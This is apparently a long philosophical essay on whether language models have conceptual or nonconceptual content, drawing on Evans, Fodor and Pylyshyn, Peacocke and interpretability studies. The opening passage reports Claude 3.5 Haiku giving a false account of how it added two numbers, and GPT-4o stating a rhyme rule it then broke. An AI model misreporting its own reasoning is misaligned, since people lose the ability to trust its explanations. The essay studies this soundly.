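Queloz and Beckmann discuss how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got there, it outputs a description of the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Other models do not seem to use the school method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to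 Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add by a process similar to turning the hand of a clock.

Claude's explanation is a false report of what it did, but whether Claude fails the strongest standard depends on how we read the standard. If a thinker only has to be able to show that her judgment is correct, Claude passes, because carrying the 1 is a sound way to show that 36 + 59 is 95. People often defend an answer with a method they didn't use to reach it. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can defend the answer by adding up eight sevens, and we don't conclude that she lacks the concept of multiplication. If the standard requires that the reasons actually guide the judgment, both she and Claude fail it in these cases.

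In a more damaging example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. Here the stated rule not only differed from the process behind the answer but also showed that the answer was wrong. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, who reported the case, call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model had real abilities, because it could explain the rule and detect the mistake. They say it lacked the connection between these abilities and its writing, which they call cross-capacity integration.

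People also break rules they can state, so one bad rhyme cannot decide whether the model has the concept. How often a model can explain a rule but fail to follow it matters more. People who can explain a rule can usually follow it, which may be part of why philosophers took giving reasons as a mark of having concepts. If this is less true of language models, a good explanation is weaker evidence that they have the concept. The evidence here comes from a few tasks and from models that had to answer without working through the problem first. A model that writes out its steps before it answers may use the carried 1, and its stated reasons would then be part of how it reached the judgment.

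The addition case also suggests where a model that has concepts might have nonconceptual content. Claude can discuss estimates and last digits, so it may well have those concepts even by a demanding standard. But its explanation of the sum didn't mention an estimate, and the pathway that estimated 92 apparently didn't draw on Claude's ability to discuss or defend estimates. If that pathway could operate in a model without this ability, its content is nonconceptual by Crane's definition, like the colour scientist's experience of red29.

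## Whether network representations recombine freely

The states in the pathway Claude used to estimate 36 + 59 may contribute only to sums. If so, many philosophers would deny that these states are conceptual, because they think a concept is something a thinker can use in many different thoughts. Evans made this idea precise in his generality constraint. Critics of neural networks have made a similar demand since the 1980s, and experiments now give some evidence of how far networks meet it.

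### Evans's constraint

According to Evans, someone who can think that the lamp is red must also be able to think that the lamp is G, for every property G she has a conception of. She must also be able to think that *b* is red, for every object *b* she can think about. So if she can think that the chair is green, she can also think that the lamp is green and that the chair is red. She need not believe these thoughts or ever have a reason to consider them. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is red.

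The reason is the same as in Heck's tomato example. Thinking that the lamp is red involves two abilities, thinking of the lamp and thinking of something as red. If the lamp were the only thing someone could think of as red, we would have no grounds for counting two abilities, and her state would be a single response to red lamps. Peacocke reached the constraint from a theory of what it is to have a concept. Roughly, someone with the concept *red* knows what it takes for any object to be red, and someone who can think of the chair knows what it takes for an object to be that chair. Someone who can do both therefore knows what it would take for the chair to be red. Heck ties the constraint to the structure of content, because belief contents have parts that correspond to these abilities and a cognitive map does not.

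Evans did not apply the constraint to everything that represents. To locate a sound, the brain has to take account of the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Evans was willing to say that the brain represents both, but he saw no reason to expect that it could also represent the speed of light. He thought this was a basic difference between human thought and the brain's information processing. A network's inner states could be limited in the same way even if the network as a whole resembled a human thinker.

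### Amounts that a pigeon cannot compare

The philosopher Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that some animal states represent things even though they fail the constraint. Pigeons, for example, can keep track of roughly how many times they have pecked a key, using what psychologists call analogue magnitude states. An animal can use these states to compare two amounts only if the ratio between the amounts is large enough.

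Suppose a pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the larger is at least 25% bigger than the smaller (the figures are invented). It can represent 40 as fewer than 50, and 44 as fewer than 55. So it has a state for 40, a state for 44 and a way of representing one amount as fewer than another. If these were concepts, the pigeon could combine them to represent 40 as fewer than 44. It can't, because 44 is only 10% bigger than 40. Yet the pigeon's states guide its choices and can be wrong, as when it pecks 40 times but behaves as if it had pecked 50 times, so they seem to have nonconceptual content.

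*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* grants that such animals probably lack concepts of numbers, but argues that they could have "numerical-ish" concepts, which represent amounts and could meet the constraint. On one version of this reply, the pigeon's state means something like "40 or so". If that includes 44, there may be no separate thought about 44 that the pigeon is unable to have. But the pigeon can tell 40 from 50, even though it cannot tell 40 from 44 or 44 from 50. If amounts fell under the same concept whenever the pigeon could not tell them apart, 40 and 50 would also fall under the same concept. The reply therefore needs overlapping concepts and a clear account of which comparisons between them the pigeon should be able to make.

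Whichever side is right about pigeons, a failure to recombine does not by itself show that a state lacks content. A network that cannot combine its state for *lamp* with its state for *green* may still represent lamps.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that nobody who knows English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could have such gaps, because it is possible to memorise one entry without another. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the connection between such abilities systematicity and explain it by the fact that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, and "loves" can take any phrase of that type on either side, a speaker who has mastered this rule can form both sentences.

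Thought seems to be systematic in the same way, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that mental representations have parts too, and therefore that there is a language of thought. They extend the argument to animals, saying it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

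They then consider a network whose units stand for a person in a particular role. Suppose it has five units, for *John as lover*, *girl as lover*, *John as loved*, *girl as loved* and *loves*:

- John loves the girl: (1, 0, 0, 1, 1)
- The girl loves John: (0, 1, 1, 0, 1)

The two vectors share only the unit for *loves*. *John as lover* and *John as loved* are as distinct in this network as *John* and *handle*. Training could just as easily give the network only one of the two thoughts as both, so any systematicity would be an accident of training. An engineer could build systematicity in by using the same pattern for John in both roles and having later processing respond to the roles. But the network would then have the structured symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn recommend. As Millière and Buckner put the dilemma, networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a classical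 symbolic system.

Systematicity differs slightly from the generality constraint. Evans gives a condition for having concepts, while Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a regularity and ask what explains it. Their examples also involve only a change of roles. A pigeon could learn to choose the larger of two amounts whether it was on the left or the right, and so be systematic in this sense, yet be unable to compare 40 with 44.

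According to Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, connectionists usually resist the dilemma in two ways. Some argue that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose, and that networks should not have to meet a higher standard than people do. Others, including Smolensky, argue that networks can have representations with real parts without implementing a classical system.

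### Chrisley's reply and its cost

Chrisley's work suggests a further reply. If a network represents the world nonconceptually, its states do not have to meet the generality constraint, so gaps in its abilities are no surprise. Chrisley and Holland say that many dealings with the world need only relatively unsystematic representation, if any. On this view, Fodor and Pylyshyn have shown that networks lack a feature of conceptual thought, but not that they are useless as models of the mind.

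Chrisley and Holland also treat systematicity as a matter of degree, though they warn that they use "systematic" as a technical term and have not worked out exactly how it relates to other uses. One code for each place is at least a step towards what Fodor and Pylyshyn want, because a network that uses a new code for the same place on every visit has nothing to recombine.

Someone who gives this reply accepts that conceptual thought is systematic and that a network with large gaps lacks it, which is most of what Fodor and Pylyshyn set out to prove. They still have to explain how a network could come to have concepts. The claim that nonconceptual content *predicts* gaps is also too strong, because states that are nonconceptual by Crane's definition might still recombine perfectly well. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about squares and triangles, the perception of animals without concepts is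 systematic too. Gaps are compatible with nonconceptual content but do not show that a network has it, because a network with no content at all could have the same gaps.

### Causal systematicity and tacit knowledge

Martin Davies argued that concepts require a certain kind of inner organisation. Someone who learns that Tom is a bachelor infers that Tom is unmarried, and she makes the same inference about Dick. If she has the concept *bachelor*, both inferences come from a single piece of understanding. Davies calls a process causally systematic relative to a pattern like this if one mechanism produces all the transitions that fit the pattern. For one mechanism to respond to both thoughts, the inner states must share some property that triggers it. A property that recurs across thoughts and determines how the system processes them is much like a word in an inner sentence. This is a natural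 way to fill in the argument from concepts to a language of thought in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*.

The argument's main premise is that having a concept requires a person's inferences to have a common cause, not just a consistent pattern. Suppose two people draw the same conclusions about bachelors, but one of them has a separate mechanism for each bachelor she has met. She would have no mechanism for the next bachelor she meets, which supports Davies's premise. If she did have one for every possible bachelor, it would be less clear that she lacks the concept.

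Davies used the same notion in an account of tacit knowledge, which lies between storing a rule explicitly and merely behaving as if one followed it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in this sense. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies sets three conditions:

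- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: one mechanism must handle all the sentences that depend on the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, and another all those that depend on the Brandenburg Gate's being in Berlin. A network that memorised each sentence separately would fail.
- Syntactic structure: inputs of the same type must share a property that engages the right mechanism.

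Davies thought networks fail the last condition because, as with Smolensky's coffee vectors, the pattern for a word changes with its context. Budding answers that the condition is stricter than necessary. Language models turn words into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, and this closeness can lead a model to process similar inputs in the same way even if they share no identical part.

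To show that this happens, Budding uses a 2022 study of the language model GPT-J by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored them a few at a time to find which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered the weights in one of these layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts alone. In one example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the network had memorised separate sentences, the change would have affected only one of them.

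Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, and others altered unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that editing other layers could work equally well, so the method for locating a fact may not find the mechanism that matters. Closeness is also a weaker guarantee than a shared part, since some nearby codes in Chrisley's mapping network led to quite different predictions.

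Even if all the conditions hold, the evidence does not show that the model's states are conceptual. The edited mechanism handles one fact in many wordings, but the generality constraint is about what the model can do with *the Eiffel Tower* and *in Paris* separately. Budding also mentions that speakers can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it. Tacit knowledge is therefore one of the clearest places to look for nonconceptual content in both networks and people.

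### Content-specific and general-purpose computation

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, argues that the debate has focused too much on how representations are built and too little on how systems process them. A computational step is content-specific if it tends to produce accurate results only because of the particular contents involved. A simple image classifier works this way. It learns to output "train" for some images and "cherry" for others, and the right response to trains is almost no guide to the right response to cherries.

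Shea calls other steps non-content-specific, or general-purpose. Given that all meerkats are skittish and that Oleg is a meerkat, a reasoner can conclude that Oleg is skittish, and the same step works with premises about sparrows and flying. Shea's example from machine learning is a network with a separate memory. Given a new situation in a video game, the network compares it with each one in its memory and favours actions that worked in similar cases. It measures similarity the same way whatever the situations are.

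Shea thinks human concepts take part in both content-specific and general-purpose computation. When a person sees a certain arrangement of fur and whiskers and thinks of a cat, she takes a content-specific step. She can then use the concept *cat* in a general-purpose step, such as an argument about all cats. General-purpose steps require more than representations with separate parts. A network could represent *lamp* and *green* separately and still need to learn from scratch what to do with each combination. If it could take general-purpose steps, it could reason about a green lamp the first time it encountered one.

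Shea expects most steps between the layers of a simple deep network to be content-specific, but makes an exception for some parts of transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to update the vector at one position in a text with information from other positions. It computes a weight for each of those positions and takes a weighted sum of the information from them.

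Some of these components, called induction heads, continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a made-up name such as "Oleg Vantor" has appeared once and the model reaches "Oleg" again, an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Oleg" and makes "Vantor" more likely. It can do this even for a name that never appeared in training. Millière takes this as evidence that language models perform general-purpose computation, though only to a degree. The regions of activation space that hold the items are not always equivalent to separate memory slots, so what the model does can still depend somewhat on which items they hold. Human reasoning also depends on content. Both people and language models judge arguments more accurately when the subject matter is familiar and plausible.

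### Keeping track of which colour goes with which object

A network that uses separate parts for objects and colours can recombine them freely, but it needs some way to record which colour goes with which object. Suppose a vector has one entry each for *lamp*, *chair*, *red* and *green*. A red lamp is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green chair is (0, 1, 0, 1). If the network represents a room containing both by adding the two vectors, it gets (1, 1, 1, 1). A room with a green lamp, (1, 0, 0, 1), and a red chair, (0, 1, 1, 0), gives the same total, so the total doesn't distinguish the two rooms.

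Symbolic programs solve this problem by variable binding, which assigns a value to a variable, as in "lamp colour = red". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found something similar in language models in 2023. They gave models a text describing where each of several people lived, then asked where one of those people lived. The results suggest that a model adds a kind of tag to the vectors for a person and a place that belong together. In the case of the room, *lamp* and *red* would carry one tag, and *chair* and *green* another. The model would find the lamp's colour by looking for the colour with the same tag.

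Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags. When they swapped the tags on two people, the models tended to assign each person the other's place. Swapping the tags on the places had the same effect, and swapping both restored the original answers. This is good evidence that the tags are separate from the things they connect, which is much of what recombination requires. Millière and Buckner note that the evidence for this mechanism comes from specific binding tasks.

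Yiwei Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer could learn to bind variables by training one on short programs that set each variable to a number or to the value of another variable, as in "x = 3, y = x". To find the value of a given variable, the network often had to follow a chain of assignments. It learned to do this, using its vector space as a memory that specialised circuits could read. Nobody built the rule into the network, so its success is not the designed exception that Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for. But they could reply that training had produced a symbolic system, which is the other half of their dilemma. Millière sees the graded character of such mechanisms as a reason to resist this description. If any system with recombinable parts counts as a language of thought, the hypothesis is no longer very informative about how minds work.

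### Tests with new combinations

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a combination they haven't been trained on. Researchers therefore often train smaller networks on artificial languages and leave certain combinations out. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included many complex commands with other verbs, but "jump" appeared only as a command on its own. The networks then got only about 1 per cent of new commands such as "jump twice" right. This performance was close to that of the phrase-book learner Fodor and Pylyshyn had described.

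Later transformers did much better on tests of this kind. Millière and Buckner distinguish lexical generalisation, which puts a known word into a familiar structure, from structural generalisation, which requires a new structure. A lexical test might present a word as the object of a sentence when it appeared only as the subject in training. Standard transformers are almost perfect on lexical tests. A structural test might present "the cat on the mat saw Emma" after training only on sentences like "Emma saw the cat on the mat", where the longer phrase is the object. In a 2022 study, standard transformers failed almost completely on structural tests.

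Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts argued in 2023 that some of the failures came from the test rather than an inability to generalise. The training sentences had accidental regularities, such as a link between a structure and its position. When the researchers removed these without changing the meanings, the same kind of network improved considerably. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which verbs stood next to their subjects. The models still chose the right verb form when many words came between subject and verb.

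Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 and trained a transformer differently, on a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own rules, which the network had to work out from a few examples. They then compared it with people on a new language of nonsense words, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle. People gave the answer the rules required in about four out of five cases. The network matched that rate and made some of the same kinds of mistake.

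Critics found that the network failed on trivial variations and that its performance depended on which label went with which meaning. It also could not handle more repetitions than its training included. They concluded that it had learned very sophisticated pattern matching, not rules. That would be fair if the standard were a symbolic program that never makes such mistakes, but people also depart from the rules. The sensitivity to labels is the most serious failure for the question about concepts, because someone who has grasped "repeat three times" should be able to apply it whatever the word for it is.

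Networks can also reach good answers by a poor method, so researchers have begun to look inside them. Tang and colleagues (2025) worked out how a transformer handled new combinations in an artificial task. Some attention heads passed on an item's position, while others retrieved the item an operation applied to. This is close to what Davies asked for, since the same components handle many different items. However, the network performs a single artificial task, and a language model may not handle ordinary sentences in the same way.

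### Whether transformers are limited to lists

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that the architecture of transformers limits how they can structure information. Klein defines a format by what a system can do with an item and what stays the same when it does so. Sorting, for example, makes sense for a list but not for a set. Sublinear formats, such as sets, have no order; linear formats, such as lists, put their elements in a single order; and supralinear formats, such as trees and networks of relations, have more structure than a single order. Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s suggested that a single order is not enough for grammar, because phrases contain other phrases. Klein concludes that human language needs a supralinear format and that transformers support at most a linear one.

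Transformers could satisfy the generality constraint even if Klein is right that they produce language by different means from people. The list *lamp, red, chair, green* keeps each colour with the right object, and exchanging the colours gives the swapped pairs. Nested thoughts, such as that Mary doubts that John loves the girl, are harder to represent as a list. But Klein allows that programmers build complex formats out of simple ones, and a list with brackets can represent a tree. The question is then whether a trained transformer performs operations that respect the brackets. Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers' computations became more tree-like when training continued long after they had mastered their examples. Klein limits the argument to very simple language models and archived the paper as a draft, while standing by its general conclusion.

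### Outputs, vehicles and the capacities of the system

Much of the disagreement comes from applying the demand for recombination to different things. Most tests of generalisation measure outputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn, like Davies, are concerned with internal vehicles, and they point out that the parts of a thought's content need not match parts of its vehicle. Evans applied the constraint to a thinker's capacities. He wanted to explain the structure of thoughts by the abilities they draw on, without assuming that thinkers manipulate inner symbols.

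Suppose two small models can handle "the lamp is red" and "the chair is green". Each is then given "the lamp is green and the chair is red" and has to name the colour of each object. Model A was trained on all four combinations of object and colour and has a separate unit for each combination. Model B was trained only on red lamps and green chairs. It has separate parts for objects and colours and links them with tags, but it has a strong bias towards calling lamps red and chairs green.

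| What has to recombine | What counts as passing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | It answers "green" for the lamp and "red" for the chair | Passes | Fails, because its habit determines the answers |
| Vehicles | The parts it used for the original pair occur in the new combinations, and later processing uses them | Fails, because no unit occurs in two combinations | Passes, if suppressing the habit leads to the right answers |
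| Capacities of the system | It can use the new thoughts in various tasks, and can do the same with other objects and colours it knows | Fails once it learns "blue" from "the door is blue", because it has no unit for a blue lamp | Passes if it can use the new thoughts elsewhere, such as in picking out a matching picture |

Model A shows why experimenters have to leave combinations out of the training data. Model B shows that a wrong answer may come from an obstacle between the representation and the output. Similarly, few people can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited mental resources rather than a missing grasp of grammar. If a network succeeds once researchers remove the obstacle, they should likewise attribute its earlier errors to the obstacle rather than to its representations.

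The system's capacities matter most for nonconceptual content, because the definition depends on which concepts the system must have. Vehicles still provide evidence, since shared parts would explain why a capacity extends to new cases. But a vehicle that does not recombine may belong to a system with many concepts, as the brain's representation of the speed of sound does. Large language models routinely handle swapped pairs of objects and colours, and the binding experiments make it unlikely that they store every combination separately. They plausibly satisfy the constraint for many ordinary subjects, at least if using a thought in several tasks is enough to count as being able to think it.

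A single network could also satisfy Evans's constraint in one domain and fail it in another, because the constraint covers only the properties of which a thinker has a conception. A model could therefore have concepts of colours even if its states for amounts resembled the pigeon's. But if a domain could be as small as two objects and two colours, the constraint would be trivial to satisfy. It is a serious test only if the domain is large and the system can connect it with others.

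Layers can differ in the same way. Early layers might respond to particular words, middle layers might bind objects to properties, and later layers might favour a familiar answer over the one the middle layers support. Only the demand on vehicles applies to a single layer, because a layer is not a thinker and has no concepts of its own. If the whole model can think about lamps and colours, the states in its middle layers may depend on that ability and be conceptual. An early state that the model could be in without that ability would have nonconceptual content, if it has any content.

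## Fine grain and analogue format

An early layer of a network may encode differences that later layers can neither label nor track. Similarly, the woman with the paint chips sees a difference between red27 and red29 that she cannot put into words. The most discussed argument for nonconceptual content is based on cases like hers. Some philosophers add that perception represents the world more the way a picture or a thermometer does than the way a sentence does. Researchers have found circles and smooth curves in the activations of language models, and these seem to fit that description too.

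### The argument and McDowell's reply

Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Applied to the paint chips, the doubt becomes an argument:

1. The woman's experience represents one chip as red27 and the other as red29.
2. She has neither the concept red27 nor the concept red29.
3. So someone can have an experience with this content without having the concepts needed to specify it.
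4. If someone can be in a state without having the concepts needed to specify its content, the state has nonconceptual content.
5. So her experience has nonconceptual content.

Step 4 is Crane's definition, so the argument supports only the state view, as Heck conceded. Most of the debate is about step 2.

McDowell rejects step 2. The woman can look at a chip and think that it is coloured *thus*, or that it is *that shade*, and the concept she uses is exactly as specific as what she sees. If she then judges only that the chip is red, she has moved from a more specific concept to a less specific one. So the loss of detail is not evidence that experience and judgment have different kinds of content.

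McDowell accepts that a concept must be usable in thought after the sample is gone, at least for a while. Kelly calls this the re-identification condition, and the woman failed it when she could not find red29 again after ten minutes. Her case is a problem for McDowell because it is typical. People's memory for colours is much coarser than their perception of them.

Bill Brewer has proposed revising the condition, and Philippe Chuard argues that no version of it is necessary for having a concept. Chuard's view has some merit. While she holds the chip, the woman can reason that this shade would look dark in the kitchen, that dark colours make the kitchen gloomy, and therefore that this shade would make the kitchen gloomy. The shade seems to be part of her reasoning, even if she will soon forget it. Kelly could answer that the chip is what keeps the shade fixed from one step to the next. But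 I find it hard to say, in a principled way, how long she must be able to keep the shade in mind without it.

Other objections do not depend on memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a priority argument, due to Heck and others, that the woman can think *that shade* only because she already sees it, so seeing it cannot consist in having the concept. Brewer replies that the experience does not cause her to have the concept, because seeing the shade just is entertaining a content that includes the concept. This reply is consistent, but it restates the view under attack more than it defends it. Heck also imagines someone who has an illusory experience of a shade that exists nowhere, so "that shade" has nothing to refer to. Kelly considers a wall partly in sunlight. Both parts look the same colour, yet they look different, and the concept *that colour* is the same for both.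 Peacocke answers that the perceiver may also have concepts for the lighting.

Even if McDowell fully refuted step 2, that would not show that experience is conceptual. As Bermúdez and Annalisa Coliva have pointed out, he would also have to show that the woman could not have the experience without the concept.

### Testing a network for fine grain

To run the same test on a machine, an experimenter could use a model that accepts both images and text, and show it plain coloured patches. Four measurements matter:

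- **Registering:** the smallest colour difference at which a probe can separate two patches using the activations of some layer.
- **Discriminating:** the smallest difference at which the model itself can say whether two patches shown together match.
- **Re-identifying:** how well the model can pick out a patch from close neighbours after the experimenter has removed the original.
- **Reporting:** how well a second copy of the model can pick out the patch from the first copy's description of it.

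A network would resemble the woman if it registered and discriminated small differences but needed much larger ones to re-identify or report a shade.

The sample is hard to remove from a transformer, because attention can retrieve information from the first picture as long as it is in the input. If the experimenter deletes the picture and everything computed from it, only the text the model wrote remains, and re-identifying becomes the same task as reporting. A fairer test would use a network that carries a limited internal state forward from one picture to the next. Consistency is also weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. A person who gives the same answer about the same shade ten times has probably retained something about it, but a network with fixed weights can do so just by repeating the same calculation.

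Some of the closest results concern numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven fairly small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. For Mistral-7B, a probe trained to estimate the size of each number from the activations had a typical error of about 2.3 per cent on these artificial questions and 19 per cent on numbers in scientific papers. Another kind of probe identified the larger of the two numbers 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

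This looks like the pattern in the paint chips, where a state carries more information than the model can express in its answers. But the same models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so they could tell such numbers apart. When the notations differed, two of the models almost always chose the second number, whatever it was. Ordinary further training on the task raised the average score from 57 to 92 per cent. The fault therefore seems to lie between the state and the answer, as it did in the imaginary model that always called lamps red. Yuchi and colleagues add that they did not test whether the models use the information their probes found, and the experiment has no step that corresponds to taking the sample away.

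### Dretske on analogue and digital coding

The fine-grain argument compares how much detail perception and thought contain. Dretske tried to recast this difference in detail as a difference in how they carry information. A state that carries the information that the chip is red does so in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the chip, and in analogue form if it does, such as that the chip is red29, square and slightly scratched. The woman's experience carries this information in analogue form, and her answer "red" carries it in digital form.

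By this definition, an image classifier turns analogue information into digital information. The activations in its early layers reflect a fire engine's colour, its position and the light falling on it, all of which the label "fire engine" omits. Whether the activations vary smoothly is irrelevant. A photograph stored as a file of whole numbers carries in analogue form the information that there is a fire engine, because the file also carries much other information.

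The distinction between analogue and digital form captures a real difference between seeing and saying, but it cannot separate nonconceptual from conceptual content. The belief that a chip is crimson carries, in analogue form, the information that the chip is red, because it also carries more specific information about the chip's colour. But nobody can have this belief without the concept *crimson*.

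### Scenario content

One starting point for Peacocke's positive account of nonconceptual content was that perception uses no units. A person can see a table as being at a definite distance without seeing it as a certain number of inches or centimetres away, whereas a sentence that gives the exact distance normally has to mention a unit.

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke specifies the content of an experience by describing ways of filling the space around the perceiver. The theorist first chooses an origin and axes that depend on the perceiver's body, such as the centre of her chest and the directions forward, left and up. For every point around her, the theorist then says whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour, texture, brightness and orientation. One complete description of this kind is one way of filling the space. If the woman sees a table as roughly two metres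 away, many slightly different ways of filling the space would make her experience correct, and the content consists of all of them:

*The experience is correct if and only if the space around her is filled in one of the ways in S.*

Here *S* is the set of fillings that the experience allows. Peacocke calls this scenario content. The theorist needs numbers and angles to describe the fillings, but the space around a perceiver can look filled in one of those ways even if she lacks the concept of an angle.

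Peacocke thought that scenarios leave something out, and he illustrated this with an example from the physicist Ernst Mach. A square tile standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond. When its appearance switches, the experience changes but the scenario does not, because every edge and surface still looks to be in the same place. Peacocke explained the change by saying that the perceiver notices different symmetries. When the tile looks like a diamond, she sees it as symmetrical about a line through opposite corners, and when it looks like a square, about a line through the midpoints of opposite sides.

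Peacocke therefore added a second layer, protopropositional content, which attributes properties and relations such as *square*, *parallel to* and *symmetrical about* to things in the scene. He holds that this layer is nonconceptual too, because someone can see a symmetry without having the concept of symmetry. Tye gives a rival account of the tilted square as part of his theory of consciousness.

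### Comparing a scenario with a depth map

Engineers train some networks to estimate, from a single photograph, how far away the surface at each point is and which way it faces. Suppose such a network processes a picture of a table in front of a wall. To turn its output into positions in space, we need one fact about the camera, its focal length, which here is 500 pixels:

*distance to the side = (pixels from the centre ÷ 500) × depth*

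The same formula works for distances up and down.

| Point in the picture | Estimated depth | Surface faces | Position in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.0 m | The camera | 2.0 m ahead |
| 100 pixels to the right | 2.0 m | The camera | 2.0 m ahead, 0.4 m to the right |
| 150 pixels below the centre | 1.0 m | Upwards | 1.0 m ahead, 0.3 m down |

With enough points, the output describes how part of the space in front of the camera is filled, and it is accurate if the surfaces are where it places them. It also illustrates content without units. If the engineers had trained the network on measurements in feet, it would output 6.6 instead of 2.0 for the wall, but the distance represented would be the same.

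The comparison is inexact in several ways. The network gives one depth for each point, whereas a scenario allows a range, so the output is closer to a single filling than to a set of them. The output also omits colour and texture, though engineers could add these. A more serious difference is that its axes are defined relative to a camera. A perceiver can turn towards a thing on her left or reach for it with her left hand, but a network that only writes its estimates to a file can do neither. A robot that used the estimates to pick up a cup would be a better match.

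The output also has no second layer, since the depth map for the tile on its corner is the same whether a person would see a square or a diamond. Some inner layer of the network might respond more to one symmetry than another, but a researcher would have to look for that separately. Finally, the resemblance does not show that the output is content for the network. Training supplies a standard of accuracy by penalising estimates that differ from measured depths, but no later part of the network uses the finished map.

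### Colour spaces learned from text

A model trained only on text can learn which colours are similar. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes earlier research which found that such models capture some of the structure of CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) measured how closely six models, one of which had also been trained on images, match CIELAB. They gave the models descriptions of colours in several languages and compared the similarities among the activation vectors with the similarities in CIELAB, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

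The scores for agreement with the CIELAB colour space ranged from 0 to about 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling towards the output. The patterns for different languages agreed with one another much better, at 0.15 to 0.7. In the layers that matched CIELAB best, a simple classifier could still sort colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the text-only models learn a geometry of colour language more than a geometry of colour perception.

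For such models, the fine-grain argument fails at step 1. People can just about see a difference of 2.3 units in CIELAB, while a description like "dark green" covers shades much further apart. A model that receives only the description cannot determine which of those shades is meant, so its state cannot be more specific than the words. It could learn finer differences from numerical colour codes, but then the text would already supply a label for every shade. Shea asks whether a language model that has learned the similarity space of colours could run simulations in it, which might count as a kind of sensory representation. The low scores suggest that the space would be a poor guide to how colours look.

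### Circles, helices and curves

A single-direction feature suits a quantity like longitude within Europe, but days of the week form a cycle, and a single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. On a circle with Monday at 0 degrees and each day 360/7 (about 51) degrees after the last, Sunday is at about 309 degrees, next to Monday. Each day then needs two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.

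Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features of this kind. Any two directions span a plane, so they needed a definition that excludes pairs of separate features. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary more or less independently, so a plane for locations would not qualify. On a circle, one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values, so the two do not vary independently.

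"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, and another arranged the months in a circle. On problems such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. When the researchers moved a model's state to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the layer's activations with averages, the answer changed almost as much as when they swapped the whole layer. GPT-2 solved only 8 problems, although it also had the circle.

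Their results also suggested that the circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly to the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" slightly to the Tuesday side. If the points between the days stand for times, the circle works like the face of an analogue clock.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and reached a different conclusion. They moved the state of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The effect changed little while the state was near a day, then jumped as the state moved towards the next. Clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

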